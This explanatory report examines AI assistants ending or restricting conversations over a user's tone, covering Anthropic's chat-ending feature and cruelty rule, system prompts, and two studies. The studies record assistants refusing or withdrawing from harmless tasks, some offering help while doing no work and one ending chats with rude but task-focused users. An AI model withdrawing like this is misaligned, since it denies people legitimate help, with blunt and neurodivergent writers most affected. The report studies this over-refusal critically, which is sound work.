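# When AI assistants end conversations over a user's tone, and whether neurodivergent people bear more of the mistakes

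## How AI assistants end or restrict conversations, and the objection to it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, such as Claude (made by Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI) or Gemini (Google). Most conversations end when the user stops typing, but in some products the assistant, or the company behind it, can also end them or limit what the user may do next. Companies use these measures mostly against people who seek dangerous material, but some measures also cover people who are cruel or insulting to the assistant.

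The objection concerns that second use. Software that reacts to hostility has to recognise it from text alone, and blunt text can look hostile. Any mistakes may fall more often on people who habitually write bluntly, including some autistic and other neurodivergent people and some people writing in a second language. (Neurodivergent people have minds that work differently from the majority's, as in autism, ADHD or Tourette syndrome.) There is little direct evidence on this. Much of the public material is companies' rules and instructions, which show what a company intends but not how often its product misjudges a user.

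### Four ways of cutting a user off

**The model closes the chat.** The language model at the core of an assistant produces text, and developers can also give it "tools", which are commands that the surrounding software carries out. One such command locks the conversation so that the user can't send anything more in it. In this report, "termination" refers only to the model's use of this command.

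**The model writes that it is stopping.** The user can still send messages. This counts as a hard disengagement if the model states unconditionally that it will not continue and gives no way to resume. If it pauses or offers to continue once the insults stop, that is a soft withdrawal. A user who believes a flat refusal may leave, just as they would if the text box were locked.

**A separate classifier can restrict the conversation.** A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, usually by scoring it and acting when the score passes a threshold. It runs beside the model and can block a reply, attach a warning or pass the conversation to a different model. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter article, reports that classifiers moved about 5% of sessions from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to an older model. It also quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code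 team admitting that the classifiers were "trigger-happy". These classifiers look for subjects such as computer security and biology, so the figure has no direct bearing on tone, but the case shows that a company may run a classifier widely while knowing that it flags too much.

**The company restricts the account.** It can warn the user, slow the service, block the account temporarily or close it. Unlike ending one chat, a restriction can affect everything the user does with the product.

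Each of these can misfire, giving a user who was not abusive the treatment meant for abusers. A misfire is a kind of false positive, the statistical term for a classifier flagging something harmless.

### Anthropic's feature of August 2025

Anthropic announced on 15 August 2025 that its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 could close chats in its consumer apps. It describes the design in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). The main motive was model welfare, meaning any morally relevant interests an AI system might have. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models have such interests and presented the feature as an easy precaution.

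When a user persists in harmful requests or abuse, Claude first refuses and tries to steer the conversation towards something useful. It may end the chat only after several such attempts have failed and no hope of a productive exchange remains, or when the user plainly asks it to. Anthropic directs Claude not to end chats where users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

Anthropic's demonstration image shows a bar at the bottom of the closed conversation that reads "Chat ended by Claude", with buttons to start a new chat and give feedback. The user can continue other conversations and start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there on a new branch. Someone whose chat is closed after forty messages can therefore reword a recent message and keep nearly all of the earlier context. Anthropic invites feedback from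 anyone surprised by an ending, but its account doesn't mention a way to have a closed chat reviewed and reopened.

This feature concerns tone less than its reputation suggests. Anthropic's examples of what the model was averse to are requests for sexual content involving minors and attempts to get information for large-scale violence or terrorism. A user could make either request politely and still meet the criteria. The announcement does mention "abuse" alongside harmful requests, but it gives no example of abuse that consists only of how someone talks to the model. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* likewise described the feature as a response to repeated attempts to generate harmful or abusive content. The objection mainly concerns tone triggers, which are rules or learned habits that make an assistant withdraw because of how something is said,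 whatever the request. The 2025 announcement doesn't clearly describe a tone trigger, but it doesn't rule one out.

Anthropic called the cases "extreme edge cases" and expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, pointed out that the company had published no figure on how often the tool fires, either in 2025 or with its new policy of October 2026, so nobody outside the company can check that expectation. The Decoder's reporter tried to provoke the model into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting. This single informal attempt suggests only that the tool is not easily triggered.

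Even a published rate would answer only part of the question. If a product had 50 million users and closed a chat on one in ten thousand of them, the vast majority would notice nothing, but 5,000 people would have had a chat closed. The objection depends on what share of those 5,000 were abusive. This share is called the tool's precision, and it can be poor even if the tool very rarely closes chats.

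### The rule against cruelty to models

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a rule solely about the treatment of its models, and it took effect on 12 November. The rule, a clause in the company's *Usage Policy*, forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It comes last in a list of cruel or psychologically harmful conduct, after items such as promoting self-harm and coordinating harassment.

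The announcement narrows this rule considerably. According to passages quoted in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026), the rule is "meant to apply only in extreme cases", where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It does not cover common forms of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research. On that reading, neither a user who swears at Claude after a third wrong answer nor a novelist drafting a torture scene has broken the rule.

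These exemptions are in the announcement. In the clause itself, only the words "sustained" and "needless" narrow the rule. Anthropic wrote exceptions into other parts of the policy, such as those for authorised security research and for tracking that people have agreed to, but the rule on cruelty has none for frustration or pushback. The gap may never matter in practice, since the company has said publicly how it intends to read the clause. It would matter more if a future reviewer, human or automated, worked from the policy text alone.

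"Needless" is harder to apply than "sustained" because a reader can see repetition in a transcript but has to infer purpose. Kimmins found it unclear how Anthropic would tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) noted that the announcement sets no precise threshold. Some rudeness also has a practical purpose that a transcript would not reveal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) describes a 50-question test by Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar in which ChatGPT-4o averaged 84.8% correct with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite. It also describes earlier work by Ziqi Yin and colleagues in which impolite wording often lowered performance, so the advice to be rude is shaky. But a user who had read only the first result might well insult an assistant, hoping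 for a better answer.

Tech Times UK reports that ending the conversation remains the main form of enforcement on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The 2025 account of editing and retrying messages dealt with consumer chat and does not describe what a programmer can recover from a closed Claude Code session.

Account restrictions are less settled. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observed that the new wording does not explicitly mention bans. Tech Times UK, citing The Verge, added that Anthropic had not confirmed whether repeat offenders could be banned. But the policy's general terms already allow Anthropic to warn a user or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access if it suspects that the user may have violated any part of the policy. That includes the cruelty clause, so on paper Anthropic could take any of these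 measures against a user it suspects of cruelty to Claude.

The policy also applies to developers who build on Claude and to the people who use their products, but Anthropic has named ending chats as its primary response only for two of its own products. For other products, it would have to rely on its general powers or on whatever the developer has built.

### What Claude's instructions contain about rude users

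Anthropic also shapes Claude's conduct through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation. The company publishes the core prompts for its website and mobile apps, and Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these do not apply to developers who use the model through its programming interface. The prompts' wording on rude users has changed at least twice in a year.

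In its November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told the model that it did not need to apologise to someone who was unnecessarily rude, mean or insulting, and that it could "insist on kindness and dignity" (Willison, 2025). Anthropic added the same lines for two smaller models. These lines allow the model to object but do not mention ending the conversation.

The prompt for Claude Fable 5 went further. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared it with its successor and found that it had allowed Claude to end the chat, after one warning, "when being mistreated" by a person who became "abusive or unkind". This is the clearest tone trigger in Anthropic's published instructions for these models. Unkindness is a matter of manner and is much less severe than the "extreme cases" in the October announcement. The prompt also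 required only one warning, rather than the several failed redirections required in 2025, although unpublished instructions may have kept the stricter procedure in place.

Anthropic dropped that passage from the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the new text. Claude still need not apologise to a rude user and should not grow submissive towards an abusive one, but the stated aim is now to "stay on the problem" and keep helping. Other lines in the prompt bear on tone as well:

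- Claude may swear, sparingly, if the user swears a lot. Heavy swearing is thus a cue for matching the user's register, not in itself a reason to leave.
- Claude should avoid speculating about anyone's motives unless asked. That fits awkwardly with a rule that turns on whether cruelty has a purpose.
- In a conversation that "feels risky or off", shorter replies are safer. This line stands among the instructions on harmful requests, but "off" is a loose word, and a model could apply it to an odd manner as easily as to a dangerous subject.
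- Anthropic's systems may insert reminders into a chat when a classifier fires. The prompt names six kinds, covering such things as images, cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property. None has a name that refers to rudeness.

The tool remained after the passage about it disappeared. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model's answer described a last resort for persistent abuse. Under the rules it described, the model first tries several times to redirect the user, then clearly warns that the chat may end, and ends it only if the behaviour continues. The answer attributed these rules to further instructions that Anthropic does not publish. A model's report of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one closely matches the 2025 announcement, which makes it more believable. If it is right, users cannot read the rules that govern termination most directly.

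Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, says Claude should feel free to set boundaries in cases of insult, malice or sustained abuse. An assistant could set a boundary by asking the user to stop, without ending the chat. Still, the inclusion of insult alone shows that the company is considering how users speak to Claude as well as dangerous content.

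Establishing which current models can close a chat is harder because the reports of October 2026 name products, not models. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the chat-ending tool in 2025, the published prompt for Fable 5 mentioned it, and Fable 5.1 described it when asked. For newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, the best guide is Anthropic's statement that chat-ending remains its primary response on Claude.ai and Claude Code.

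### Other companies

Microsoft's Bing chatbot ended conversations before Anthropic's did. Soon after its release in February 2023, users began getting a stock reply that it preferred not to continue the conversation, and they then had to start a new topic. Within about ten days of the launch, Microsoft also limited every user to five turns per conversation and fifty per day, because long sessions had produced strange and sometimes threatening replies. A turn limit is blunt, but it treats all users alike and doesn't require judging anyone's tone.

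In April 2023, Snap announced that My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, would use OpenAI's moderation software to assess how severe harmful content was, and that it would temporarily restrict access for people who misused the service. Because the classifier's output informs a decision about the user and not just about one message, a mistake can restrict someone's access to the chatbot, which is worse than a blocked reply.

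OpenAI, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, reserve the right in their terms to suspend accounts that break their rules, but this does not show that any of them restricts people for being rude to a chatbot.

### The objection in five premises

The objection is easier to test in parts. It makes five claims:

1. Assistants sometimes withdraw because of a user's tone.
2. They sometimes do so when the user meant no abuse.
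3. These mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, in particular neurodivergent people and people writing in a second language.
4. The mistakes do real harm.
5. The reasons for withdrawing do not justify the mistakes, because gentler means exist.

Published documents give some support to the claim about tone. Fable 5's instructions allowed it to end a conversation over unkindness, and the October 2026 rule covers conduct towards the model. In Anthropic's defence, the company has since removed that instruction and confined the rule to extreme cases. Instructions also show only what a model may do, so tests of behaviour are needed to find out how often assistants actually withdraw over tone.

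The claim about mistakes depends on distinguishing directness from abuse. Directness means stating a request, correction or disagreement without softening words. Abuse is repeated language meant to demean or threaten the recipient. A user who types "Wrong. You ignored the second condition. Do it again." is being direct. If the assistant fails five times and the user sends much the same message each time, the transcript shows a series of curt rebukes, and repetition is one of the signs of cruelty under Anthropic's rule. The rule's exemption for pushback should protect this user if the model recognises the messages as pushback. Measuring how often it does would require a sample of closed chats and a careful judgement of each, and Anthropic has not published even the number of closures.

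A company could burden one group more than others without being prejudiced or knowing who its users are. If a rule penalises a style of writing that one group uses more often, it will penalise that group more often. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for a rule that is the same for everyone but burdens one group more. The claim that this happens here is the step in the argument that most needs evidence. It assumes both that the groups in question write differently on average and that the software classifies the difference as hostility, and either assumption could be false. Software might also misclassify blunt people of every kind at the same rate, which would be a problem of accuracy but not of fairness between groups.

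The harm from wrongly cutting a user off depends heavily on the kind of restriction. When Claude ends a conversation in its consumer chat, the user can edit a message and continue, so the practical loss is usually small. Suspending an account that someone relies on for work or help with daily tasks is far more serious. A person who meant no offence may also be hurt when a machine treats them as an abuser, perhaps after many similar misunderstandings with people. This harm is plausible, but it can't be inferred from the design of any feature and needs separate evidence.

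People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the last premise, which compares closing a chat with the alternatives. Under this premise, there may be good reasons to let an assistant withdraw, including model welfare, but they don't require closing the chat when the assistant could give a warning, ask what the user meant or carry on with the task. Anthropic's own prompt for Fable 5.1 describes an option of this kind, in which the model keeps its self-respect and keeps working. If that protects whatever closing the chat would protect, the case for closing chats over tone alone is weak. Anthropic's position appears to be that a small number of users will go on being cruel whatever the model tries, and that the model should be able to end those chats.

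## Directness, rudeness, frustration and abuse

Anthropic's exemption for frustration and pushback works only if whoever reads the transcript, usually Claude itself, can tell them apart from abuse. This is hard, partly because the terms describe different kinds of things. Directness is a way of wording a message, while frustration is a feeling that may or may not show in the text. Rudeness is a judgement that someone has shown less consideration than the listener could expect, and abuse is a pattern of conduct.

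| | Wording | Target | Intent | Repetition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | No softeners such as "please" or "could you" | The work or the point in dispute | To get something done or put right | Makes no difference | Often none; may seem cold |
| Frustration | Varies; often swearing, capitals or short bursts | The obstacle, though the nearest listener may catch it | To let off annoyance, or no aim at all | Tends to grow as failures pile up | May unsettle the listener |
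| Rudeness | Breaks a norm the listener holds | The listener's standing | Deliberate or accidental | Once is enough | Offence, at least in someone's eyes |
| Abuse | Any, including courteous wording | The one addressed | To demean or threaten | Part of the definition | Harm or fear, if the target can suffer either |

A single message can be direct, frustrated and rude at once, and it can also be part of sustained abuse. Abuse can be gently worded, as when someone writes "Bless you, I know thinking is hard for you" forty times.

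A transcript shows wording and repetition. It often shows the target, although "you're useless" may refer to the last answer rather than to the assistant. A reader has to infer intent and effect. Of directness, rudeness, frustration and abuse, Anthropic forbids only abuse, which also depends most on intent.

### Face, and the weight of a request

The most influential account of why people soften what they say is *Politeness*, by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1987). *Politeness* describes striking parallels in how speakers of different languages build polite sentences, and attributes them to a shared concern for "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the public self-image that each person wants to claim.

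Dimitrova-Galaczi explains in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that face has two parts. Positive face is the desire for others' approval, and negative face is the desire to be left unimpeded. Much ordinary talk threatens one or the other. A request intrudes on the listener's freedom, while a correction implies that the listener got something wrong. Brown and Levinson called these face-threatening acts.

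A speaker who wants clean dishes can choose how much threat to make. "Wash the dishes" is the bald form and the most threatening. "How about washing the dishes for us?" appeals to solidarity, and "Could you do the dishes?" leaves the listener room to decline. "I wonder if we have any clean dishes" is only a hint. The speaker can also say nothing. Which form suits the occasion depends on the weight of the act:

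weight = social distance + the listener's power over the speaker + degree of imposition

Heavier acts need more softening. On an invented scale from 0 to 5 for each term, asking a new manager to rewrite a long report might score 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, and most people would hedge. Asking a sister for the salt might score 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so just saying "Salt" would be enough. Brown and Levinson also recognised that people set face aside in emergencies and when efficiency matters more.

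On this account, a bald command is not hostile in itself. "Redo it" is ordinary between close colleagues on a deadline but insulting to a stranger doing a favour, so anyone judging the words needs to know the relationship.

Critics object that the formula treats politeness as a strategy that a speaker chooses to reach a goal. Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews work that describes much of Japanese politeness as closer to an obligation. Even "Today is Saturday" has no neutral form in Japanese, because the speaker must use an ending that marks the relationship with the listener. If convention requires a marker, leaving it out can come across as a slight even when the speaker had no strategy.

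### Impoliteness and the hearer's judgement

Brown and Levinson explained how people avoid giving offence. In 1996 Jonathan Culpeper, a linguist at Lancaster University, argued that giving offence needs its own account, and he reversed their list of politeness strategies. A speaker can bluntly attack a listener's face, which is their desire for approval and freedom. A speaker can also target the desire for approval through name-calling or exclusion, or the desire for freedom through threats or ridicule. The other strategies are sarcasm, which is obviously insincere politeness, and withholding expected politeness, for example by not thanking someone for a present.

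Under Culpeper's 2005 definition, impoliteness occurs when the speaker intentionally communicates an attack on face, when the hearer perceives the behaviour as an intentional attack, or both. His 2011 book defined impoliteness as a negative attitude towards behaviour in a particular context, based on what people expect, want or think ought to happen. Under this later definition, intention can make the offence worse but is not essential.

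Under Culpeper's definition, a message can be impolite because the reader perceived an attack, even if the writer attacked nobody. This is the case that worries people about AI assistants. Showing that a message was impolite therefore does not show that its writer did anything wrong, so a rule that penalises people needs more than impoliteness to justify it.

Many linguists now object to politeness theory in general because whether an utterance is polite depends on how the people involved judge it, not on the words alone. Rudick and Dick McGeough (2019), in *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness*, review challenges to three supports of Brown and Levinson's theory: the speaker's intention, the assumption that conversation is cooperative, and Goffman's idea of face. If the critics are right, no software can detect rudeness in a text. At best, it can predict how certain readers would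 judge the text, and the prediction depends on which readers are chosen.

The objection is easier to accept in a moderate form, in which wording narrows the range of reasonable judgements, sometimes to one, but leaves it wide for the curt messages at issue here. In its extreme form, the objection would make wording irrelevant. That seems wrong, because almost any reader would judge an hour of unprovoked insults the same way.

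### What the words mean when the listener is a machine

Directness and frustration carry over easily, since they belong to the message and the user. Rudeness and abuse need a listener of some sort.

Brown and Levinson's formula gives a request to an assistant very little weight. Nobody has shown that rewriting a paragraph imposes on a model in any way that matters to it. The model has almost no power over the user, although being able to end the chat gives it a little. Social distance is hard to score. With a total near zero, the formula predicts that unsoftened commands like "Wrong. Redo it." will be normal, much as people type bare keywords into a search engine.

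Language models learned largely from text that people wrote to each other, where a blunt command is more likely to offend than one given to a machine. If a model judges users' commands by the same standard, it will read hostility into wording they chose because it was quick. Only tests of assistants' behaviour can show whether they make this mistake.

Whether a model has face to threaten is a separate question. Anthropic wrote something like it into the November 2025 prompt, which let Claude insist on kindness and dignity. Another theory of politeness applies even if the model has no inner life. Dimitrova-Galaczi quotes Fraser and Nolen, who define politeness as abiding "by the rules of the relationship", which can change as a conversation goes on. The company can write some of these rules, and a user who breaks them is rude. But many users have never read the company's rules and don't think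 of themselves as being in a relationship with a program.

Abuse is even harder to judge, because the intent to demean depends on what the user believes, and users with different beliefs might type the same words. Someone who thinks Claude is no more aware than a printer can't mean to humiliate it in the full sense. Someone who thinks Claude might suffer, and tries to make it suffer, has that intent. A user who doubts that Claude is aware but enjoys acting out cruelty on something that answers like a person falls between the two.

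The effects of abuse are no easier to establish. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) lists three parties the rule might protect: the machine; the speaker, whose habits may change with practice; and everyone else, including people the speaker later talks to and models trained on the record. EconoTimes noted that Claude's optional memory can carry context between chats and that Anthropic may use some consumer conversations to improve later models, but that neither fact shows that an insult permanently changes a deployed model. A definition of abuse that required proof of harm to the model would be unusable at present, so a rule against abuse has to rely on the pattern of messages and on inferred intent.

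### Eight test messages

The words "sustained" and "needless" in the clause, and "no discernible purpose" in the announcement, limit Anthropic's rule. All three qualify "abusive or cruel", which the clause doesn't define, so a reader should first decide whether the behaviour is abusive or cruel at all. Three hours of curt corrections, for example, are sustained but not cruel.

"Needless" and "no discernible purpose" can also lead to different judgments. A user who insults Claude to let off steam has an obvious purpose but could have done so in some other way. The insult is needless but not purposeless, so the announcement is more lenient than the clause. The word "discernible" also makes the outcome depend on what a reader can make out, as well as on what the user had in mind.

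Anthropic attaches none of these limits to its ban on bullying or harassing people, which is in the same list. A user can therefore break the policy by using Claude to humiliate someone once, but not by insulting Claude once.

The following messages are invented.

1. **"Wrong. Redo it."** This is directness and nothing more. It happens once, concerns an answer and has an obvious purpose, so no condition applies. A problem could arise only if the reader took the missing "please" for contempt.

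2. **"You left out the second column. Put it back."**, sent five times word for word. The repetition is plain and so is the purpose. Tech Times UK counts repeated attempts to correct mistakes among the things the policy is not intended to prohibit. Some doubt remains if the assistant restored the column after the second message and the user kept going, although a faulty connection or an automated script could explain that too.

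3. **"This fucking date parser is broken again."** The swearing is about software. A filter that looked for obscene words would flag the message, but no condition of the rule applies to it. If the assistant wrote the parser, the message is also criticism of its work, which is pushback.

4. **"STOP ADDING COMMENTS TO MY CODE."** Many readers take capitals as shouting. They may equally be emphasis or a stuck key. Someone who types in capitals all day satisfies "sustained" as far as the typography goes, but has only given instructions.

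5. **"You deleted the one file I told you to keep, you useless idiot."** Most people would call this rude. The insult is needless in the strict sense, since the complaint is complete without it, but it is not sustained and its cause is easy to see. Suppose the user goes on to put "idiot" in each of the next thirty messages while the work continues. The conversation still has a purpose, but the insults may have none. Anthropic's wording leaves open whether a purpose in the task excuses cruelty in the manner.

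6. **"My brother texted 'you're a pathetic waste of space'. What do I say back?"** The user is the target of this insult and wants help. Quotation marks make that clear. Without them, or if the user pastes in a whole hostile exchange before explaining, the text can look like insults with no task.

7. **"Bad robot! Next one."**, at the end of sixty messages in a row. The user says this from habit, and it has no more meaning than a drum of the fingers. It is sustained. It is needless, because it does nothing for the task. Its purpose is not discernible, because it has none or because the purpose is private, such as comfort or rhythm. All three limits therefore fail to protect the user, and everything rests on whether the phrase counts as abusive or cruel. "Bad robot" is mild enough to pass. If the habitual phrase is "I hate you", it may not be.

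8. **"You're worthless. Say you're worthless."**, with variations, for an hour and with no task. This is the clearest case for the rule, and it meets all three conditions on its face. Yet a researcher who measures how a model responds to insults would produce the same transcript, and so might a novelist trying out a villain's lines. Anthropic exempts both, but neither has to announce the purpose in the chat.

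The exemption for frustration may not help the user in message 7. It covers "common versions of user frustration", according to the passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Read literally, that wording excludes uncommon ways of showing frustration, as well as habits that have nothing to do with frustration. Anthropic may have meant only to reassure ordinary users. But the word "common" gives the least assurance to people who express themselves in unusual ways, who are the most likely to need an exemption.

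### Two people, one transcript

Suppose that Nadia and Tom each send an assistant the same thirty messages with the same pauses between them, including "Useless. Again." and "Are you even reading this?" Nadia despises the assistant and enjoys putting it down. Tom feels no contempt. By "useless" he means he can't use the draft, and he asks whether the assistant is reading because he suspects the file didn't load.

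A system that decides from text alone has no basis for treating Tom and Nadia differently. Randomness in the model's output might close one chat and leave the other open, but only by luck. If the system closes both chats, it closes Tom's by mistake, and if it closes neither, Nadia carries on. A more capable model would do no better with the same text, because the text doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes them.

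This limits precision. If 80 of every 100 people who would write this transcript are contemptuous, ending their chats is right 80% of the time. If only 20 in 100 are contemptuous in a group that habitually writes this way, the same decision on the same words is right 20% of the time for that group. These figures are made up, but they show how one rule can be much less accurate for some people even when the text is identical.

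One view is that Nadia and Tom get fair treatment. Rules of conduct normally govern what people do, and they did the same thing. Both can also learn in advance which behaviour to avoid. The case is stronger if the aim is to protect the model, because it receives identical input from both, and any harm the messages might do to it would be the same. Treating the two differently would also require information from outside the conversation. The system would have to infer their feelings, keep a profile of each or ask for a diagnosis, all of which risk prejudice and intrusion. Anthropic forbids customers to build systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If a system excused people like Tom, people like Nadia could also pretend to be like him.

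The opposing view is that the rule forbids cruelty with no discernible purpose, and a transcript is only evidence of that cruelty. Nadia and Tom produced the same evidence without doing the same thing. The evidence looks damning because most people who write like this are angry or scornful, so Tom is judged by other people's habits. Complying is also harder for him. Nadia can stop whenever she likes and loses only some amusement, whereas Tom has to check every sentence for a meaning he doesn't intend, in a tool he may have chosen because he thought he wouldn't have to. The transcripts are also identical only because the assistant never asked about the tone. If it had written "Are you annoyed with me, or is the draft wrong?", Tom would probably have explained about the file. Nadia might have lied, but then she would have had to start behaving like someone with a task.

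Whether Nadia and Tom can fairly be treated alike depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to protect the model from certain words, treating them alike is fair, because they used the same words. If it is meant to prevent cruelty, equal treatment is harder to justify, because enforcing the rule condemns the person as well as the text. Anthropic's rule is closer to the second kind, since it refers to cruelty and purpose. The argument about intrusion is a good reason not to collect diagnoses or guess at emotions, but a much weaker reason not to ask Tom a question, because he can choose what to disclose.

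## When current assistants withdraw from a user

The objection's first premise is that assistants sometimes withdraw because of a user's tone, and so might end a chat with someone like Tom. A test of this premise has to vary the tone while keeping the request harmless, because otherwise the model may be reacting to what the user wants.

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on eight models and is the most direct evidence on the premise.

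### Five messages, from a request to sustained abuse

The researchers used eight scripts, two each for coding, factual questions, planning and writing. Each script has five user messages. The first is a neutral request, and the next four escalate from frustration to insult, personal abuse and sustained abuse, while the task stays the same. The researchers ran each script three times in English and three times in Chinese, for a total of 48 conversations per model. They accessed the models in July 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and added no system prompt.

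Three other language models then labeled every reply by majority vote, seeing only the reply and the user message just before it. They distinguished hard disengagement from soft withdrawal, which included replies where the assistant ended the exchange but offered help later or in a new chat. They also recorded separately whether the assistant said help was still available and whether the reply contained any work on the task.

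These are the results for the fifth message, out of 48 conversations per model:

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Said help was available | Did some task work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 |
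| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 |

Across all eight models, 62 of the 384 final replies were hard disengagements and another 142 were soft withdrawals, so the assistants withdrew in more than half of the conversations, even though the task was always harmless. This supports the first premise well, at least when the tone is as bad as it was in these conversations.

The differences between models are too large to be luck. Guey and colleagues shuffled the model names 100,000 times within matched conversations, and no shuffle produced as much variation in hard disengagement as the real data. Gemini also ranked highest whichever script they left out. Models with no hard disengagements in 48 conversations may still disengage occasionally, since a model that flatly ended 5% of such conversations would have about a one in twelve chance of ending none in 48.

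Human coders checked a large sample of the machine labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the human and machine labels agreed at 0.84 for hard disengagement but only about 0.65 for soft withdrawal. The counts of soft withdrawal are therefore rough, partly because the category covers everything from a short pause to a polite refusal to go on.

Gemini's flat endings were typically brief, such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and none of its final replies mentioned the user's tone. "Understood" could mean that the model interpreted the last message as a dismissal, in which case some of these replies are closer to compliance than to a reaction against abuse. Either way, the assistant stopped without telling the user why.

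### Available, but no longer working

Claude Fable 5 never flatly ended a conversation. It said it was still available in all 48 final replies, but it did some of the task in only 7 of them. A user who needed a bug fixed would usually have received an offer of help but no fix.

This means the user has to send at least one more message, in a tone the model will accept. Someone who knows they have been abusive can easily work out what to change. It is harder for someone who believes they have only been reporting a fault, because they don't see anything they should stop doing. They may send the same complaint again, which looks like more of the same behaviour. Guey and colleagues didn't test this, since every user in their scripts really was abusive by the end.

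An assistant can object to a user's tone without withdrawing. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 each objected in 36 of 48 final replies, but still did some of the task in 38 and 44 replies, respectively. A reply counted as doing some of the task if it had substantive content, so some of that work may have been wrong or irrelevant.

The test gave Fable 5 neither the system prompt from Anthropic's apps, which at the time let it end a chat after one warning, nor a command for closing the chat. Fable 5 may have been quicker to leave in the app than these figures suggest, or slower if it had unpublished instructions to keep trying.

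### The results closest to a misfire

The objection is about users who are blunt but not abusive, so the early messages matter more than the last one. Across 384 conversations, no model produced a hard disengagement in the first three turns (the neutral request, the frustration and the first insult). There were 4 after the fourth message and 62 after the fifth. On this evidence, current assistants don't flatly end a conversation because a user is annoyed once or insulting once.

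Guey and colleagues also ran a small comparison in which the user stayed frustrated for all five messages but never insulted the assistant. Hard disengagement occurred in 1 of these 64 conversations, compared with 11 of the 96 escalating conversations on the same two tasks. That one reply is the closest the study comes to measuring a mistaken withdrawal.

If the 64 conversations are treated as independent, the 1 in 64 result is consistent with any true rate from about 0.3% to 8%. Each model had only eight of these conversations, so a model that cut off one frustrated user in ten would still have cut off none of them about 43% of the time. The researchers don't treat the comparison as proof that insults cause the difference, because the two sets of messages also differed in variety, severity and number of repetitions.

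The comparison also tested frustration rather than directness. None of the scripts had a user who stayed calm and curt throughout, writing "Wrong. Redo it." several times. Such a user might do better than a frustrated one because their messages contain less emotion, but might do worse over thirty messages. Five turns are too few to tell.

The paper also gives the rate of soft withdrawal only for the final turn, so a model could have stopped working after the first sign of annoyance without this showing in the published figures. The rate for earlier turns would be especially useful for Fable 5, which withdrew softly but never flatly.

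Several other limits bear on the objection:

- The study recorded what models wrote, and no product closed a session. In the four conversations where a model announced an ending after the fourth message, the script sent the fifth message anyway, and only one of the four replies was another flat ending. A user who ignores the announcement may find the assistant still responding.
- The prompts were synthetic, so the rates do not show how often real users meet these replies.
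- None of the messages came from a sample of autistic or other neurodivergent writers. The study can't show whether their messages would have fared differently.
- Hard disengagement was about equally common in English (30 of 192) and Chinese (32 of 192), though individual models leaned in different directions. This compares two languages and says nothing about people writing in a second one.
- The models date from July 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.

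### A test with a working exit

*AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026) came closer to testing actual termination. Mehta, an independent researcher, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a command that ended the conversation in the test software and told it to use the command only as a last resort, in instructions paraphrased from Anthropic's 2025 announcement. Mehta then ran 96 conversations using scripts of five to eight user messages.

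| Type of user | Chats ended by the model |
|---|---|
| Asks the model to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Keeps pushing for harmful content | 8 of 16 |
| Sends pointless messages in a loop ("what", "ping") | 2 of 8 |
| Rude but focused on a task | 2 of 12 |
| Insults the model more and more | 0 of 16 |
| Insists that the model exists to serve them | 0 of 12 |
| Begs the model not to leave | 0 of 12 |
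| In distress | 0 of 8 |

The model ended 2 of 12 conversations with people who were rude but working, and none of 16 with people who were simply abusive. That pattern would be nearly the reverse of what Anthropic intends if it held in general, but the numbers are far too small to establish it. They are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 45% in the first group and as high as 19% in the second, so the two groups might not differ at all. Even so, both endings were full misfires with a working tool, and Mehta counts them as cases of the model ending conversations too readily. Identifying them also doesn't require interpreting a transcript, only checking whether the tool ran.

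It is unclear why the model left those two users. It had to record a reason each time it used the tool, and Mehta reports that the option for persistent abuse went essentially unused. More likely, the model treated the conversations as unproductive. That would be a different risk for blunt users from the one the objection describes. The model might classify someone who sends the same correction five times as a person it can't help, rather than as cruel.

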